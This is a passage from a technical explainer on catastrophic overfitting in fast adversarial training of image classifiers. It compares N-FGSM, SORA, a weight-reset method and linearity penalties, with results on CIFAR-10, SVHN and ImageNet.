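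A random start shortens the step, which explains part of why FGSM training works at larger ε on CIFAR-10, but apparently not all of it. Training with a random start worked up to ε = 9/255, where the formula gives a typical step length equal to that of a plain FGSM step of 8/255. Plain FGSM training had already failed at that length.

On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw only the random-start version collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.08% accuracy under PGD for plain FGSM training and 16.49% with the random start. Small differences in the set-up, or chance, may determine which method collapses this close to the limit.

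### Adding more noise

N-FGSM is a stronger challenge to the short-step explanation, because it makes the perturbations longer. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a change to the training image, made before the attack begins:

1. Draw a random shift η for every pixel value, between −k and k. The usual choice is k = 2ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Take a full FGSM step of size ε from there.
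4. Train on the result without projecting it back into the box around the clean image.

N-FGSM adds noise of up to k = 2ε to each pixel value before taking a step of ε, so a pixel value can end up 3ε from where it started. If the noise and the gradient's sign are roughly independent, the typical perturbation length is √(k²/3 + ε²) per pixel value. At ε = 8/255 this is about 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and about 7.1/255 for the random-start version. N-FGSM therefore has the longest perturbations of the three, but it avoided the collapse at values of ε where the other two failed.

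The length of the perturbation doesn't explain why one method collapses and the other doesn't, whether we measure all of it or only the part added after the gradient computation. The second measure may be more relevant because the linear approximation starts from the noisy image, but that part is as long as a plain FGSM step.

The noise appears to be necessary, since training without it collapsed even with larger steps. With k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, while training collapsed with a step of 1.5ε. More noise made longer steps usable again. Noise without an attack gave little robustness, and projecting back into the box lowered robustness.

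N-FGSM is still compatible with the idea that linearity matters. At the end of training, its loss surface looked smooth, much like GradAlign's, while the surfaces for plain and random-start FGSM were distorted. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that strong noise implicitly regularizes the surface, which would keep it linear enough for a full-length step. They cite older theory that training with noise limits how quickly a function can change. Their evidence comes from plots of finished networks, so it shows that smoothness and stability occur together, but not which comes first.

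The noise in N-FGSM does not always prevent the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues had to use more noise on SVHN at ε = 12/255 and with a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With a 200-epoch schedule, Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw N-FGSM collapse at 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10, and at 8/255 and above on SVHN. Adding ELLE-A, an explicit linearity penalty, prevented these collapses. For a wide network trained for 30 epochs at 26/255, adding it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22%.

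### Adapting the step during training

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues published in 2026, shortens the step when the surface bends. It measures the bending with the slope ratio, which compares the slope at the end of the attack's step with the slope at the start. Each update works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box and compute the input gradient g there. Let p be its sign.
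2. For every pixel value, draw a separate step size between 0 and the current limit α*, and move in the direction of p.
3. Compute the loss at the attacked image and run backward to get both the weight update and a new input gradient g′.
4. Update a running average v of the slope ratio: v ← (1 − β)v + β · pᵀg′/‖g‖₁.
5. Set the limit for the next batch to α* = min(α_max, α₀/(1 − v)), or to α_max if v is 1 or more.

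When the loss surface is linear, v is 1 and the steps can be as long as the method allows. When the slope decreases along the step, v drops and the maximum step length shrinks.

The rule comes from treating the loss as quadratic. On the overshoot curve 3 + t − t²/6, the slope after a step of 2 is a third of its starting value. With α₀ = 2, the formula gives 2/(1 − ⅓) = 3, exactly where the loss peaks.

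In practice, SORA measures the ratio over random steps instead of a fixed step of α₀, so it adjusts the limit gradually and doesn't jump to the peak. With α₀ = 8 on the same curve, the limit would settle near 6.9 and the average step would be about 3.5, still close to the peak.

This should work well against an overshoot but offers less protection against a misdirected step, since shortening a step doesn't change its direction. The random start and the separate step sizes add some variety, but the method still takes every sign from one gradient. It also uses one limit for a whole batch, so images with unusually curved loss surfaces can still get steps that are too long.

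Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse across several datasets and architectures using the same settings. They also report that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier fast methods, with higher clean accuracy and almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, SORA training also avoided the drop in PertAlign that accompanies the collapse of plain FGSM training. As with N-FGSM, changing the attack seems to have kept the surface more linear without a curvature penalty.

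### Going back to averaged weights

Pan changes the weights during training but not the attack. After every epoch, the method measures accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10. If accuracy is more than a set amount below its previous best, the method replaces the current weights with their running average. A run allows at most five of these resets, with at least three epochs between them.

The reset works together with a training loss that compares the network's scores before and after the attack:

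L(x) + (a/B) · ‖Z − Z_adv‖_* + m · ‖z − z_adv‖₂².

Here z and z_adv are the class scores for one clean image and its attacked version, and Z and Z_adv collect these scores for a batch of B images. Both a and m grow during training. The last term penalizes differences image by image. The middle term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, to penalize patterns of difference across the batch.

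This loss alone did not reliably prevent the collapse. The penalties compare the network's scores only at the two ends of the attack's step. If those scores are the same, the penalties are zero, even if the network gives a wrong answer in between.

With resets, the four CIFAR-10 runs all stayed robust and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the strongest PGD-trained network in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Pan reports 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above the multi-step reference with roughly half the computation. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain over the best earlier fast method was 0.59 points. These figures can't be compared with the 30-epoch results for GradAlign and ELLE because the training protocols differ.

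Pan presents the reset as a consequence of the drift account, in which the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss. The reset's success is only indirect evidence for that account, since returning to any healthy earlier copy would presumably restore robustness too. It is also compatible with the linearity account, because a reset restores useful gradients as well as robust weights. During the collapse of plain FGSM training, the averaged network kept a cosine of 0.75 to 0.83 between the training attack's direction and PGD's, while the current network's cosine fell to zero.

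The method does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too. It also cannot respond to failures that PGD-10 misses, such as the one in one of Pan's runs without resets.

### Sufficient but not necessary

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) argues from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. A single network that stays robust with low linearity is enough to show that high linearity isn't always necessary. Sufficiency needs more evidence, because a successful run shows only that the penalty worked in that case, and a simple network's loss surface may have fewer ways to become non-linear than a deep network's.

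Theory supports the claim that a linear loss is not necessary, since FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression even though the loss is curved. A deep network whose gradient entries mostly keep their signs across the box could in principle also train well with FGSM, even if its loss were far from linear by a measure such as the linearization error.

The evidence from deep networks is weaker. ELLE-A applies its penalty only when the linear approximation error rises unusually, and at 8/255 it was 1.5 points more robust than ELLE under AutoAttack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' plain FGSM run also stayed robust for a while, even though its error was much larger than in the ELLE run. So training doesn't need the straightest possible surface, and forcing one may reduce accuracy somewhat. But these networks were still fairly linear, and the N-FGSM and SORA results also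 suggest that the surfaces stayed smooth. None of these remedies gives a clear example of a deep network that avoided the collapse with a strongly curved surface.
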